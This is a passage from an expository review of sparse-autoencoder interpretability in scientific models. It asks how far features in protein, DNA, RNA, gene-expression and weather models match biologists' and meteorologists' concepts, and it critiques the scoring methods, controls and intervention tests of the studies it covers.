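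Simon and Zou take the gap between 46 matching neurons and 2,548 matching features as strong evidence of superposition. The raw counts exaggerate the gap, because the autoencoder has 32 times as many features as there are neurons, and the share of features that match is less than twice the share of neurons. The number of distinct concepts is better evidence, since most of the 143 concepts that match a feature don't match any single neuron. The other 290 concepts on the list, about two thirds, have no matching feature, so this small model either lacks many of the biologists' categories or represents them in a form that the autoencoder missed.

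Some of the matches depend on the scoring rule for domains. Simon and Zou calculated precision per amino acid but recall per domain. For the tyrosine recombinase feature, which is active at only two positions in each enzyme, this raised recall from 0.011 to 1 and F1 from 0.02 to 1. With an F1 of 0.02, the feature would not have counted as a match.

Their rule counts a domain as covered if a feature is active anywhere in it, which makes the F1 threshold easy to pass. When recall is 1, an F1 of 0.5 requires a precision of only one third, because 2 × ⅓ / (1 + ⅓) = 0.5. A feature could therefore be named after a domain even if almost two thirds of its active positions lay outside it. Many features can also share a name, with an average of at least 17 matched features per concept. The name then identifies the proteins in which a feature is active, but not what the feature responds to within them.

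Two other choices favoured familiar concepts. Simon and Zou trained 20 autoencoders for each layer and analysed the one whose features best matched Swiss-Prot. They also divided the proteins into halves at random, so close relatives could fall on both sides. A feature that passes on the first half may then pass on the second because the two halves contain much the same proteins.

Larger versions of ESM-2 appear to contain more of the concepts biologists use. According to the notes to InterPLM's *Sparse Autoencoders for ESM-2 (650M)*, dictionaries for the 650-million-parameter version capture more known concepts than those for the smallest version, which has 8 million. *Scaling Sparse Autoencoders to Interpret Protein Structure Prediction*, by Yang, Yang and Parsan, reports a significant increase for the 3-billion-parameter version. These results are some evidence that better protein models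 don't replace familiar concepts with stranger ones, although a larger model could gain both kinds at the same time.

### Categories narrower than the biologist's

Features that share an annotation often respond to different things. Simon and Zou found three features that match the barrel of TonB-dependent receptors, proteins that bring nutrients through the outer membrane of some bacteria. One has an F1 of 0.998 and is active almost only in these receptors. The other two, with scores of 0.793 and 0.611, respond to beta barrels in general. Another group of features is active in kinases, enzymes that attach phosphate to other molecules. Each responds to a slightly different place around the catalytic loop, where the reaction happens, and one responds to the helix and sheet just before the loop.

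Adams and colleagues found the same tendency in the 650-million-parameter ESM-2. They found several specialized features for alpha helices but no generic one. One feature is active at the start of a helix, another only in helices buried inside the protein, and another only when the helix is long enough. A biologist would understand these categories from a few examples, though none is the textbook category of a helix.

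Many other features are specific to one protein family. One, for example, is strongly active in the central helix of beta-lactamases, the enzymes that let bacteria break down penicillin, and only weakly active in similar helices elsewhere. Adams and colleagues called a feature family-specific if its activity could identify the members of a family with an F1 above 0.7. They first grouped the Swiss-Prot proteins by similarity so that near-duplicates would not inflate the scores. Family-specific features were most common in the early-to-middle layers. This suggests that ESM-2 represents proteins partly by ancestry, as biologists do, and not only by general structures such as helices and strands.

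The autoencoder may be responsible for some of this narrowness. Allowing fewer active features per amino acid or enlarging the dictionary produced more family-specific features. Adams and colleagues also acknowledge that TopK may increase feature absorption. Suppose a dictionary has one direction for helices and another for beta-lactamases. A residue in a beta-lactamase helix should activate both, but the autoencoder can use one fewer of its *k* active features by learning a single direction that combines the two. The general helix feature then doesn't activate in beta-lactamases, which makes it look as if the model represents their helices separately from other helices.

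Adams and colleagues trained linear probes on the features, instead of the raw activations, to find out which features matter for properties that biologists measure. The probes did about as well as ordinary ones on four tasks, and better in most layers at predicting secondary structure. Each weight in such a probe belongs to a feature that a person can look up. In the fourth layer, the feature with the most weight for helices detects proline, an amino acid that often sits at the ends of helices because it disrupts their hydrogen bonds. The probe relied on this correlation, and ESM-2 had no general helix feature at that depth. A probe on raw activations would have shown how accurately helices could be predicted, but not that the prediction relied on proline.

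Other probes led to mechanisms that cell biologists already knew. When Adams and colleagues predicted which proteins go to the cell nucleus, the top features responded to nuclear localisation signals, short tags that direct a protein there. One kind of tag has two clusters of positively charged residues separated by a stretch of variable length, and a feature in layer 28 is active on both clusters even when that length varies. The probes that predicted the temperature at which proteins lose their shape relied mostly on simple amino acid composition, such as a shortage of glutamine.

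Many of the features that helped predict whether hamster cells would produce a given human protein were hard to interpret. One feature that predicts whether a protein sits in a membrane is mainly active on runs of alanine, a pattern that is easy to recognise but whose relevance to membranes is unclear. Adams and colleagues suggest that such features could come from biases in the data, limitations of the autoencoder or the model, or undiscovered biological mechanisms. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* describes a model adapted to predict the heat resistance of nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. The model's features included both known stabilising elements, such as disulfide bonds, and residues that nobody had previously linked to stability.

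### Descriptions by language models

Swiss-Prot annotations label fewer than 20 per cent of the features in Simon and Zou's dictionaries. That is lower than the 25 per cent in the table, perhaps because the table shows the best layer, or because their method counts pairs of features and concepts, so one feature can count twice. For the rest, they used a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They chose about 1,200 features at random and, for each, gave Claude a table of some 40 proteins with their names, families, annotations and levels of feature activity. Claude wrote a description of what activated the feature, then used it to predict how strongly each protein in a new set would activate the feature.

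The median correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.72, so a typical description accounted for about half of the variation in activity. Descriptions predicted activity almost as well for features without a good Swiss-Prot match as for the others. One of these features responds to a coil built from repeats of six residues, a structure that biologists know but Swiss-Prot does not annotate. A missing annotation is therefore weak evidence that a concept is unfamiliar.

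The test is less demanding than it may appear, because Claude predicted only the feature's highest activity anywhere in each protein and could see the protein's name and family. A description such as "active in enzymes that transfer sugars" might identify the right proteins and score well even if the feature actually responded to an obscure arrangement of residues found only in those enzymes.

Gujral and colleagues at MIT also used Claude to interpret features. According to MIT News, they expanded the protein model's representations to 20,000 nodes and asked Claude to compare the active nodes with what biologists know about each protein, such as its function, family or location in the cell. Candido and colleagues at Biohub (2026) had language-model agents describe all 16,384 features in a dictionary for ESMC, a more recent protein language model. Having a description of every feature is convenient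 for biologists, but a language model will usually supply a description when asked. The number of descriptions therefore does not show how many features people understand, unless somebody tests what each description predicts.

Sometimes a feature correctly detects a motif or domain that is missing from the database's annotations. One of Simon and Zou's features marks a single residue in the Nudix box, a motif in enzymes that break down certain nucleotides. All but one of the proteins in which it was highly active had the motif annotated in Swiss-Prot. The exception also has a Nudix motif, according to InterPro, another database. Simon and Zou found a similar omission for a domain of protein-cutting enzymes. Such omissions count as false positives and lower the F1 score, whereas the lenient rule for domains raises it.

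### Changing a feature and watching the output

Simon and Zou also tested whether features affect what ESM-2 predicts. They chose a simple, measurable pattern from collagen, the main protein of skin and tendons, in which every third amino acid is glycine. Three features are active on glycines in such repeats. The researchers took a short sequence with a glycine in second place and a hidden amino acid three places later. They increased the three features' activations at that glycine, left the hidden position unchanged, and let the remaining layers run as usual.

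Raising these features increased the probability ESM-2 gave to glycine at the hidden position. In longer sequences, the effect extended to several further repeats and weakened with distance. For comparison, Simon and Zou raised three features that respond to glycine in general, which changed only the prediction at the position where they were raised. Both sets of features are active on glycine, so this difference is good evidence that the first set carries information about the repeat. However, Simon and Zou tried only a few sequences, and they tested only the effect of raising the features. Measuring how much ESM-2 depends on them in real collagen would require switching them off there.

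A zinc finger is a harder target because this small fold needs several residues in the right places to hold a zinc ion. *Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models through Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that intervening on selected features of the smallest ESM-2 model could steer it towards generating sequences with zinc finger domains.

Adams and colleagues raised family-specific features and found that the resulting sequences changed least at positions that evolution has conserved within the family. They conclude that the steered model retains information about the family. The pattern could also arise because ESM-2 is usually most confident at conserved positions, so almost any moderate disturbance would probably change them least. Raising randomly chosen features by the same amount would help separate the two explanations.

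Another approach is to change the protein and observe the features. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* compares normal proteins with variants that differ by a single amino acid. When a variant lowered the activity of a named feature, such as one for a kinase domain, at more positions, the protein lost more function in laboratory tests. The features were not trained on those tests. This connects the named features to measured protein function, which agreement with a database cannot do. However, a damaging mutation may disturb named and unnamed features alike. The result would favour the biologists' categories only if the named features tracked the damage better than the unnamed ones.

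### Models that learn from solved structures

Structure predictors need separate treatment because of their training data. ESM-2 is trained only on sequences, so any geometric concepts inside it must come from patterns that folding has left in evolved sequences. ESMFold feeds the output of the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2 into a further network, the folding trunk, and is trained to predict measured atomic positions. A contact is a short distance between two residues, so finding contacts in the trunk, which learned to predict residue positions, is much less surprising than finding them in ESM-2.

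Yang and colleagues studied ESM-2, the language model that feeds ESMFold. In *Structure, Not Sequence*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) examined ESMFold's trunk, which has 48 blocks. Each block maintains one set of 1,024 numbers for every residue and another set of 128 numbers for every pair of residues. ESM-2's activations have no equivalent of the pair set. Liu and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders on both sets at five depths, with 16 features active at a time.

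They then measured what the trunk features add to the language model. For each property, they trained one probe on the last layer of ESM-2 and another on that layer plus the trunk features. The scores are AUROC values, which give the probability that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Property | ESM-2 alone | With trunk features |
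|---|---|---|
| Contact between two residues | 0.636 | 0.954 |
| Whether paired strands run parallel or antiparallel | 0.873 | 0.959 |
| Metal binding | 0.978 | 0.992 |
| Beta strand | 0.961 | 0.969 |
| Active site | 0.978 | 0.984 |
| Burial inside the protein | 0.827 | 0.827 |

The gains are large for relations between two residues and close to zero for properties of one residue. Shuffling the trunk features across examples changed scores by up to 0.010, and metal binding is the only single-residue property whose gain exceeds that, by a small margin. Burial is informative because its score had plenty of room to improve but did not. Liu and colleagues conclude that the trunk gets its information about individual residues from ESM-2 and computes the geometry of pairs itself.

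The increase of 0.318 for contacts overstates how much of that geometry is new. The probe on ESM-2 received the final activations of two residues and their elementwise product, but not the attention maps, from which Rao and colleagues could read contacts after fitting to twenty proteins. The trunk makes contacts far easier to find in the activations, but ESM-2 had already computed many of them.

A language model labelled 8,567 of the trunk's features. Of the features for pairs, 91 per cent received geometric labels, such as strand pairing or the spacing of residues along a helix, compared with 57 per cent of the features for single residues. Liu and colleagues checked the labels by swapping the prompts for the two kinds of feature. The pair features remained geometric, but the geometric share of single-residue features fell from 57 to 32 per cent, even though the new prompt asked about spatial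 relations. The character of many single-residue labels therefore depended on the prompt. The original prompt also required the language model to place every single-residue feature in one of seven categories, including burial, contact and functional site, with no category for features that made no sense to a biologist.

Tests against predicted structures give firmer support to some of the names. In 201 proteins with no functional annotations, the disulfide feature flagged 1,121 cysteines as bonded to another cysteine. In the predicted structures, 594 of them (53 per cent) had another cysteine close enough to bond with. The feature is clearly related to disulfide bonds, but if the other 527 are really unbonded, it does not match the chemical category exactly.

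Liu and colleagues also estimated which features drive others at different depths of the trunk. Removing an upstream feature changed the downstream feature 1.42 times as much as an equal-sized control disturbance did, so the links are real but modest on average. Known biochemistry supported about 73 per cent of them. For example, a feature for leucine drives one for contacts between distant parts of the chain. This makes sense because leucine tends to be buried, and buried residues touch one another. Among the links that biochemistry did not support, a feature for glycine and histidine drives one for pairs of bonded cysteines, although neither glycine nor histidine can form a disulfide bond. One of the two labels may be wrong. If both are right, the trunk combines familiar categories in a way that biochemistry does not explain and that a list of recognisable features would not reveal.

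## Motifs, gene parts and pathways in DNA and gene-expression models

A protein language model receives sequences that biologists have already located in the genome and translated into amino acids. A genomic language model has a harder task, because most of an animal's DNA does not code for protein. If it forms categories such as exon or binding motif, it has divided the sequence in some of the same places biologists do.

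### Gene parts in Evo 2

*Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues (preprint 2025, *Nature* 2026), reports the broadest search for such categories. The researchers studied the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2, which was trained on 2.4 trillion DNA letters, whereas the 40-billion-parameter version was trained on about nine trillion. They trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 26 of 32, where the model computes 4,096 numbers for each DNA letter. The autoencoder has 32,768 features, of which an average of 64 are active at a time. Its training data was a billion letters, half from bacteria and archaea and half from organisms such as animals, plants and fungi.

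Goodfire, the interpretability company that built the autoencoder, tried several layers of Evo 2 and concentrated on the one whose features looked most biologically interesting at first inspection (*Interpreting Evo 2*, 2025). This was a sensible way to find recognisable features, but it means the results may not be typical of the rest of the network.

To match features to gene parts, Brixi and colleagues used what they call contrastive feature search. They took 50 exon-rich segments of human chromosome 1 and gave each feature a score for each gene part:

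score = Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(4*m*ᵢ − 3)

Here *f*ᵢ is the feature's activity at letter *i*, and *m*ᵢ is 1 if the letter belongs to the gene part and 0 otherwise. The score adds up the activity inside the part and subtracts three times the activity outside it. A feature active at strength 1 on 90 letters inside exons and 10 outside would score 90 − 30 = 60. The researchers then inspected the features that most often ranked in the top 20 and chose one for each part.

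The search found separate features for coding sequence, introns, the first letters of an exon and the last letter of an exon. The last-letter feature is active before the model has received any of the intron that follows. Introns almost always begin with the letters GT, so a model that predicts the next letter can reduce its loss by anticipating where an exon will end.

The researchers calculated precision, recall and F1 for these features on 1,000 human genes. For the exon-start feature, they counted the first 25 letters of each exon as the correct region because the feature tended to be active there. The score measures how reliably the feature marks the start of an exon. It cannot show that the feature and the biologist's category have the same boundaries, because the researchers fitted the region to the feature. They also trained a probe on exon labels, and it reached an AUROC of between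 0.82 and 0.99 in eight species it had not been trained on. The probe had a hidden layer of 1,024 units, so some of the exon recognition could happen in the probe rather than in the model.

Human categories also shaped Evo 2's training data, although the model was trained without labels. In the first stage of training, over half of the data consisted of gene transcripts, other known functional sequences and stretches of DNA around annotated genes. About 9 per cent consisted of transcripts in which the researchers had used a special character to join the exons, each with 32 letters of the surrounding DNA. The position of that character showed where an exon had ended, so the exon-boundary features are weaker evidence that a model can learn human concepts from raw DNA. The coding-sequence feature is better evidence because it is also active on bacterial genes, and the researchers did not cut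 up bacterial genomes in this way.

To test whether the exon features generalise, Brixi and colleagues applied them to a gene from the woolly mammoth, which was not in the training data. The features picked out the gene's exons and introns. However, the test was not very demanding, because the training data included the African elephant, a close relative of the mammoth.

The evidence that Evo 2 uses some of these categories comes mainly from changes to its input. Cells read coding DNA in groups of three letters, called codons, and the third letter often makes no difference to the resulting protein. When researchers mutated single letters near the start of genes, changes to the first two letters of a codon lowered Evo 2's probability for the sequence more than changes to the third. They also inserted early stop codons, which cut the protein short. Most organisms have three stop codons, but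 some single-celled ciliates use only one of them, TGA, and Evo 2's probabilities reflected the difference. It needed between 4,000 and 8,000 letters of surrounding sequence to identify the ciliate code. These results are good evidence that the model's predictions depend on codons and on which genetic code a species uses.

Deleting one letter from a gene shifts every later codon, which usually ruins the protein. In mutated human genes, a related Evo 2 feature was more active after such a shift, or after an early stop codon, than after milder mutations. Evo 2 also has features whose activity follows the helices and sheets of the proteins that *E. coli* genes encode. The researchers chose these by correlating every feature with AlphaFold's predicted structures. They are weaker evidence than a feature chosen without reference to structure, because the best of 32,768 features will correlate somewhat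 with almost anything.

### A virus feature that responds to repeats

A prophage is viral DNA that has been inserted into a bacterium's chromosome. To find a matching feature, Brixi and colleagues searched 100,000-letter windows around prophages in 100 microbial genomes for the feature whose activity differed most between the prophage and its surroundings. That feature, number 19746, was also active on known prophages in *E. coli*.

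The same feature was active in CRISPR arrays, where bacteria store a record of past infections. An array is one short sequence repeated many times, with spacers between the repeats. Spacers are fragments copied from foreign DNA, such as that of invading viruses. Detecting viral DNA would explain the feature's activity on spacers, but it was also active just after the final repeat, so the researchers altered the array to find out what it was responding to.

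| Change to the array | Activity on the spacers |
|---|---|
| Scramble every spacer, keep the repeats | Unchanged |
| Replace all repeats with the same made-up sequence | Lost on the first two spacers |
| Replace each repeat with a different made-up sequence | Pattern lost |

In this array, the feature does not depend on the spacers' viral origin, because scrambling the viral sequences left its activity unchanged. A made-up sequence can also replace the natural repeat once it has recurred a few times, which suggests that the feature responds to whatever lies between regular repeats. Arc Institute's 2026 post *Evo 2* describes work by Breslow and colleagues in which the model made predictions from examples in its input. That ability could explain why activity returned after the first two spacers.

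Brixi and colleagues conclude that Evo 2 associates spacers with viruses and has not simply memorised viral sequences. On this interpretation, the model has something like a concept of foreign DNA and uses context to identify it. The feature could also combine two separate patterns, viral genes and the gaps between repeats. Or it could represent a broader category that includes both prophages and spacers, such as DNA that is hard to predict from the surrounding genome. The test involved one array in one species, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

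*LAMBDA* (Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues, 2026), an independent benchmark for telling viral from bacterial DNA, gives a better idea of how closely the feature matches prophages. The researchers ran the feature on 80 bacterial genomes containing 386 known prophages and scored it with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. After they smoothed the signal and grouped it into regions, the feature averaged 0.636. A classifier trained on Evo 2's activations reached 0.680, and geNomad, a specialised program that also compares sequences with known viral genes, reached 0.794.

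A score so close to a trained classifier's is impressive for one direction in a dictionary learned without labels. But that score is an average, and results varied considerably between genomes. In some, the feature was active almost only in prophages, while in others it was noisy or active elsewhere. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Evo 2 may have learned too little about some groups of bacteria, or that it spreads the information over several features.

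They also tested how much of the distinction comes from training. On fragments of 8,000 letters, half viral and half bacterial, a linear probe on Evo 2's activations scored 0.974. The same probe scored 0.704 on a copy of the network with random weights. A probe can therefore detect much of the difference between viral and bacterial DNA before the network is trained, so a high probe score alone is weak evidence of what training added.

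The errors suggest that these models detect a wider category than prophages. At least two versions of the DNA models in the benchmark flagged each of 305 regions outside the known prophages. Lindsey and colleagues reviewed these regions manually and judged 22 to be likely prophages that earlier curators had missed. Many of the others showed only weak signs of a virus or were other kinds of mobile DNA, which moves between genomes and shares some genes with viruses. Feature 19746 was also active in unannotated regions containing genes for integrases and invertases, enzymes that insert or flip pieces of DNA. "Mobile DNA", which is also an established concept in biology, may be a better name for the category than "prophage".

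None of these tests changed the feature inside Evo 2 and measured the effect on its predictions. Goodfire reported early signs of success at steering the model through its features but found this considerably harder than with language models. The preprint's abstract says that Evo 2 autonomously learns biological features, while the abstract of the *Nature* version, *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, more cautiously refers to representations associated with them.

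### Binding motifs and RNA folds

For transcription factor motifs, Brixi and colleagues started from the features and looked for names afterwards. They ran Evo 2 on 1,000 human promoters, the stretches just before genes, and collected the 31 letters around each place where a feature was active. They then counted how often each letter occurred at each position and calculated the position's information content:

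information = 2 + Σ *p* log₂ *p*

The sum is over the four letters, and *p* is each letter's share at that position. A position that always has the same letter carries 2 bits of information, a position with equal shares of all four carries none, and a position with 70 per cent A and 10 per cent of each other letter carries about 0.64 bits. A motif appears as a run of informative positions. The researchers compared these patterns with a catalogue of known motifs and found close matches. However, they chose the final examples by hand, so the matches do not show how common such features are.

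Evo 2's predictions depend much less clearly on binding motifs than on codons. When researchers used the 7-billion-parameter version's probabilities to distinguish real motifs from control sequences, the model was right about 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The review *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* (Nagai, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) explains why training without labels captures regulatory DNA poorly. Evolution preserves the activity of a regulatory region more than its exact letters, so many different sequences can do the same job. The letters that matter are also sparse, so a model that must predict every letter is trained mostly on the background. In proteins, by contrast, coevolution between touching residues gives the model a strong signal.

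Much smaller models also contain motif detectors. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models*, Guan, He and Zhang (2025) studied a small version of HyenaDNA trained only on the human reference genome. They trained a dictionary of 8,192 features on its third layer and compared them with binding sites on chromosome 14 from the JASPAR database. Some features detected a single letter, such as cytosine. Others matched the motifs of transcription factors, including members of the zinc finger family, with fairly high precision but variable recall.

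When a feature has low recall, it may detect only one version of a motif, or the model may divide the motif among several features. The JASPAR sites are places where the DNA resembles a known motif, and a transcription factor may never bind to many of them in a living cell. A feature can therefore match JASPAR well without distinguishing real binding sites from similar-looking DNA.

Nagai and colleagues point out that, besides feature absorption, autoencoders often split one biological concept among several features. Researchers then name the features from indirect evidence, such as overlap with annotations or resemblance to a motif, so Nagai and colleagues recommend testing features more directly with virtual experiments on the input. Removing a pattern from a sequence shows whether an effect depends on it, and inserting the pattern into many random sequences shows whether it is enough to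 produce the effect. The CRISPR test was an experiment of this kind, and it changed the interpretation of a feature that had looked simple based on its overlap with annotations.

The problem is more serious in a study of RNA. An RNA molecule can fold back on itself, forming stems, where two stretches pair up, and hairpin loops, where the chain turns round. In *SAE-RNA*, Kim and Nam (2026) trained dictionaries of 10,240 features on six layers of RiNALMo, an RNA language model with 650 million parameters. They gave GPT-5 statistics on each feature, example sequences with their structural labels and a list of known motifs, and asked it to name the feature. One feature in layer 9 was named a stem feature because about 75 per cent of its activity was in stems, and one in layer 18 was active almost entirely in hairpin loops.

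The evidence for other names is much weaker. One feature that responds to runs of uracil was labelled a stem feature, though only about 50 per cent of its activity was in stems. Stems make up a large share of a typical folded RNA, so a feature unrelated to structure might reach a similar figure. Many of the named features also respond to runs of a single letter, and the letters may explain the association with stems or loops. Kim and Nam acknowledge that their study does not establish that the features correspond to definite biological concepts.

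### Pathways in gene-expression models

Gene-expression models receive a list of the genes active in one cell, with some indication of how active each gene is, rather than a DNA sequence. Geneformer receives the genes ranked by activity, while scGPT receives a value for each one. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, trained autoencoders on every layer of both models, with 32 features active for each gene.

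To name a feature, he took the 20 genes on which it was most active and tested whether they overlapped with a known group of genes more than expected by chance. The groups came from five databases of pathways, protein interactions and transcription factor targets. For example, if a pathway contains 100 of 5,000 genes, 20 genes picked at random would include 0.4 of them on average. Fewer than one in 20,000 such random sets would include five or more. A feature counted as matched if it passed this test for at least one group, after a correction for the number of tests.

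| | Geneformer | scGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 18 | 12 |
| Cells in the model's training data | about 30 million | about 33 million |
| Active features, all layers | 82,525 | 24,527 |
| Share matched to a known group | 52.4% | 31.0% |
| Median specificity when switched off | 2.36 | 0.98 |

Many of the groups are well known. A feature in Geneformer's first layer is most active on genes that control cell division, and one in a later layer is most active on genes that organise mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell's energy. The share of Geneformer's features that match a group falls from 59 per cent in the first layer to 45 per cent in the ninth, then recovers to 56 per cent in the twelfth. The gap between the two models is hard to interpret because Kendiukhov used cells from one leukaemia cell line for Geneformer and cells from several human tissues for scGPT.

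For the last row of the table, Kendiukhov chose 50 richly annotated features in one layer of each model, set each to zero in turn and ran the remaining layers. He then divided the average change in the model's output for genes in the matching group by the average change for all other genes. A ratio of 1 would mean that removing the feature affected both sets of genes equally. In Geneformer, 30 of the 50 features had a ratio above 2, and six of those had a ratio above 10. In scGPT, none reached 2. Kendiukhov attributes scGPT's result to the test, in which he had to give every gene the same expression value because the original values were missing.

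The Geneformer result is evidence that the features affect predictions, but part of the result follows from how the groups were chosen. A feature is named after the genes on which it is most active. Setting it to zero changes the activations of those genes most, so their outputs would probably change most whatever the feature represented. A more informative test would measure the effect on genes in the pathway on which the feature had been inactive. If the predictions for those genes changed too, the model would be using the feature to connect the pathway's genes to one another.

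### Co-expression without regulation

A biologist's idea of a pathway includes what controls what. To test whether Geneformer's features reflect this control, Kendiukhov used data from other researchers' experiment in silencing individual genes. He chose 100 silenced genes, 48 of which encode transcription factors with known targets. For each gene, he took 20 cells, found the features whose activity had changed, and tested whether the top genes of those features included the known targets more often than expected.

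Silencing changed at least one feature in 92 of the 100 cases. But the changed features corresponded to the genes that the silenced factor normally controls for only 3 of the 48 transcription factors (6.2 per cent), far below the 30 per cent that Kendiukhov had set as the threshold for success.

The dictionary might have been the problem, since it was trained on a single cell line in which many transcription factors do little. Kendiukhov trained another on a mixture of that line and cells from immune tissue, kidney and lung. The new dictionary succeeded for 5 of the 48 factors, none of them among the original three, which suggests that some or all of the successes were chance. He concludes that the limitation is in Geneformer itself.

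Kendiukhov reached the same conclusion from attention weights in a companion paper, *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026). Attention in the two models reflected protein interactions in early layers and gene regulation in late ones, but this structure did not help predict the effects of altering genes. Simple scores for individual genes predicted these effects with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.88, compared with 0.70 for attention. Disabling the heads that seemed to track regulation did not make the models' predictions worse.

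A gene-expression model can learn which genes work together without learning what controls them. Genes that a cell needs for the same job tend to be active at the same time, which biologists call co-expression. A model trained to predict one gene's activity from the others can reduce its loss by grouping co-expressed genes, and these groups will often coincide with textbook pathways. The model may not learn which genes control the others, because the direction of control need not affect its loss.

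Let *A* and *B* be the activities of two genes across many cells, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Three different mechanisms can produce a correlation of 0.8 between them. Now suppose an experimenter silences *A*, forcing it down to −3.

| Mechanism | Correlation of *A* and *B* | Average of *B* after silencing *A* |
|---|---|---|
| *A* controls *B*: *B* = 0.8*A* + noise | 0.8 | −2.4 |
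| *B* controls *A*: *A* = 0.8*B* + noise | 0.8 | 0 |
| A third gene controls both | 0.8 | 0 |

In undisturbed cells, the best prediction of *B* is 0.8*A* under all three mechanisms, with an average squared error of 0.36, so a model can't learn which mechanism is at work from such data on *A* and *B* alone, however much there is. Measurements of other genes can sometimes narrow the possibilities, but training a model only to fill in missing values does little to make it learn the mechanism. Transcription factors are especially hard because cells often control them by modifying the finished protein, which doesn't show up in the RNA counts. Kendiukhov recommends including data from altered cells in training, so that a model has to predict the effects of an intervention.

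The figure of 3 in 48 may still understate what Geneformer has learned. The test used only 20 cells per silenced gene, and an average of only 2.5 features changed each time, which left few genes to compare with the known targets. The database of targets is also far from complete. A useful check would be to count how many of the 48 factors have targets that are detectable in the raw counts from the same cells. If that number were also about three, the low figure would mainly reflect limits in the data, not in the model.

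Rezaei Jafari and colleagues simulated cells with 128 genes and a fully specified regulatory network, so they didn't have to rely on incomplete databases. They trained a version of scGPT on 8 million undisturbed simulated cells, then trained it further, together with a module for predicting responses, on data that included a million cells with altered genes. They traced which input genes contributed to each prediction and compared the result with the true network. Their conclusions about what the model had learned depended strongly on whether they used the complete network or only part of it as the reference. Nobody has the complete network for real cells, so any conclusion about what a model has learned from them is provisional.

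## Storms, vorticity and sea ice: observation and intervention in weather and fluid models

Physicists have had the governing equations for moving air and water, unlike those for gene regulation, since the nineteenth century. Researchers can therefore change a concept inside a physics emulator, run the forecast, and check whether the altered weather or flow still obeys those equations. Such work is recent, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models* (2026) notes that researchers had not yet applied these methods extensively to weather models.

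### Cyclones in GraphCast

GraphCast represents the globe as a mesh of 40,962 points, and each of its 16 processing layers computes 512 numbers for every point. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, ran the model on 40 years of weather records and trained a TopK autoencoder on the eighth layer. The autoencoder had 4,096 features, with 32 active at each point.

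To find features that match known weather patterns, the researchers used crowdsourced maps that outline tropical cyclones, atmospheric rivers (long, narrow bands of water vapour) and blocking events (stalled high-pressure systems that hold up the usual flow of weather). They trained a separate probe on each feature's activity alone. Feature 3243 identified tropical cyclones with an F1 score of 0.48, compared with 0.01 for the best single neuron. The feature is active in every major ocean basin and follows individual storms, including Hurricane Ida in 2021 and Typhoon Hagibis in 2019.

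Both scores look worse than they are because cyclones are rare, with about 10,000 mesh points outside a cyclone for every one inside. A detector that caught 90 per cent of the cyclone points and wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of the others would raise more than 100 false alarms for each correct detection, and its F1 would be about 0.02. A score of 0.48 is therefore strong, and a neuron that scores 0.01 may still carry some information about cyclones.

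The dictionary added much less for the other two phenomena. A single neuron already identified atmospheric rivers with an F1 of 0.30, perhaps because rivers coincide with high water vapour, which is close to one of the model's inputs. No feature in any of the dictionaries matched blocking events; the best F1 was 0.1. Blocking is as well established in meteorology as the cyclone, but GraphCast either does not use the category or represents it in a form that these dictionaries missed.

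These results all came from one autoencoder per setting. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, trained five autoencoders on the same layer, differing only in their random starting point, and compared their features with the official tracks of 205 cyclones. The best feature had an F1 of 0.512 in one autoencoder and 0.345 in another. These scores are medians over time, so they are not directly comparable with the 0.48. Every autoencoder had some kind of cyclone feature, but information about a storm's position and pressure was spread over several features, in a way that varied between autoencoders.

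The leading feature's boundaries also differ from the official ones, and its category is closer to "well-developed cyclone" than to "cyclone". In late August 2019, when forecasters were already tracking Hurricane Dorian, the feature was weak and covered only part of the storm. Its F1 had risen to 0.846 by 1 September, when Dorian was near its peak, and fell again as the storm decayed.

From the eighth layer onward, the leading feature matched the storm's position six hours later better than its current position, which makes sense in a network that forecasts weather. Liu and colleagues stress that their measurements show what the features correspond to, not whether the model uses them.

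### Sea ice and the untrained network

Two features in MacMillan and Ouellette's dictionary rise and fall with the extent of sea ice, one in the Arctic and the other in the Antarctic. Sea ice is not among GraphCast's inputs or outputs. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that the model must infer the ice's extent, because ice affects the air above, but they claim to have shown only a correlation.

The sea-ice feature may have a simpler explanation in the model's inputs. According to the model's paper, *GraphCast* (2022), these include latitude and longitude, a map of land and sea, incoming sunlight, the time of year, and the air temperature two metres above the surface. Sea ice has a strong yearly cycle, so a feature that combined "near the pole" with "late winter" would track it closely without representing ice. The air is also much colder over ice than over open water, so the temperature input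 could indicate where the ice ends. A better test would be to remove the yearly cycle and check whether the feature is unusually weak in years with unusually little ice.

As a control, MacMillan and Ouellette trained another autoencoder on a copy of GraphCast with random weights, which had learned nothing about the weather. Its features also had daily and seasonal cycles, so these cycles are not evidence of learning. The most active features in the random network responded mainly to particular regions, whereas those in the trained network looked more like weather.

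Beylich, Tempest and colleagues (2026) also trace the daily cycle to the inputs. In *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*, they skipped all 16 of GraphCast's processing layers and converted its initial encoding straight into a forecast. The predicted changes in surface temperature still had a correlation of 0.94 with those of the full model. They attribute this to the information about place, time and sunlight in the model's inputs.

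The control leaves the sea-ice features in doubt, because a random network also produces features tied to regions and features tied to seasons, and a feature tied to both could track the ice. The cyclone feature is better supported. Cyclones move and appear on no fixed schedule, so a feature that tracked only place or date would not reach an F1 of 0.48. MacMillan and Ouellette did not report how well the random network's features matched cyclones or ice, and those two scores would resolve much of the doubt.

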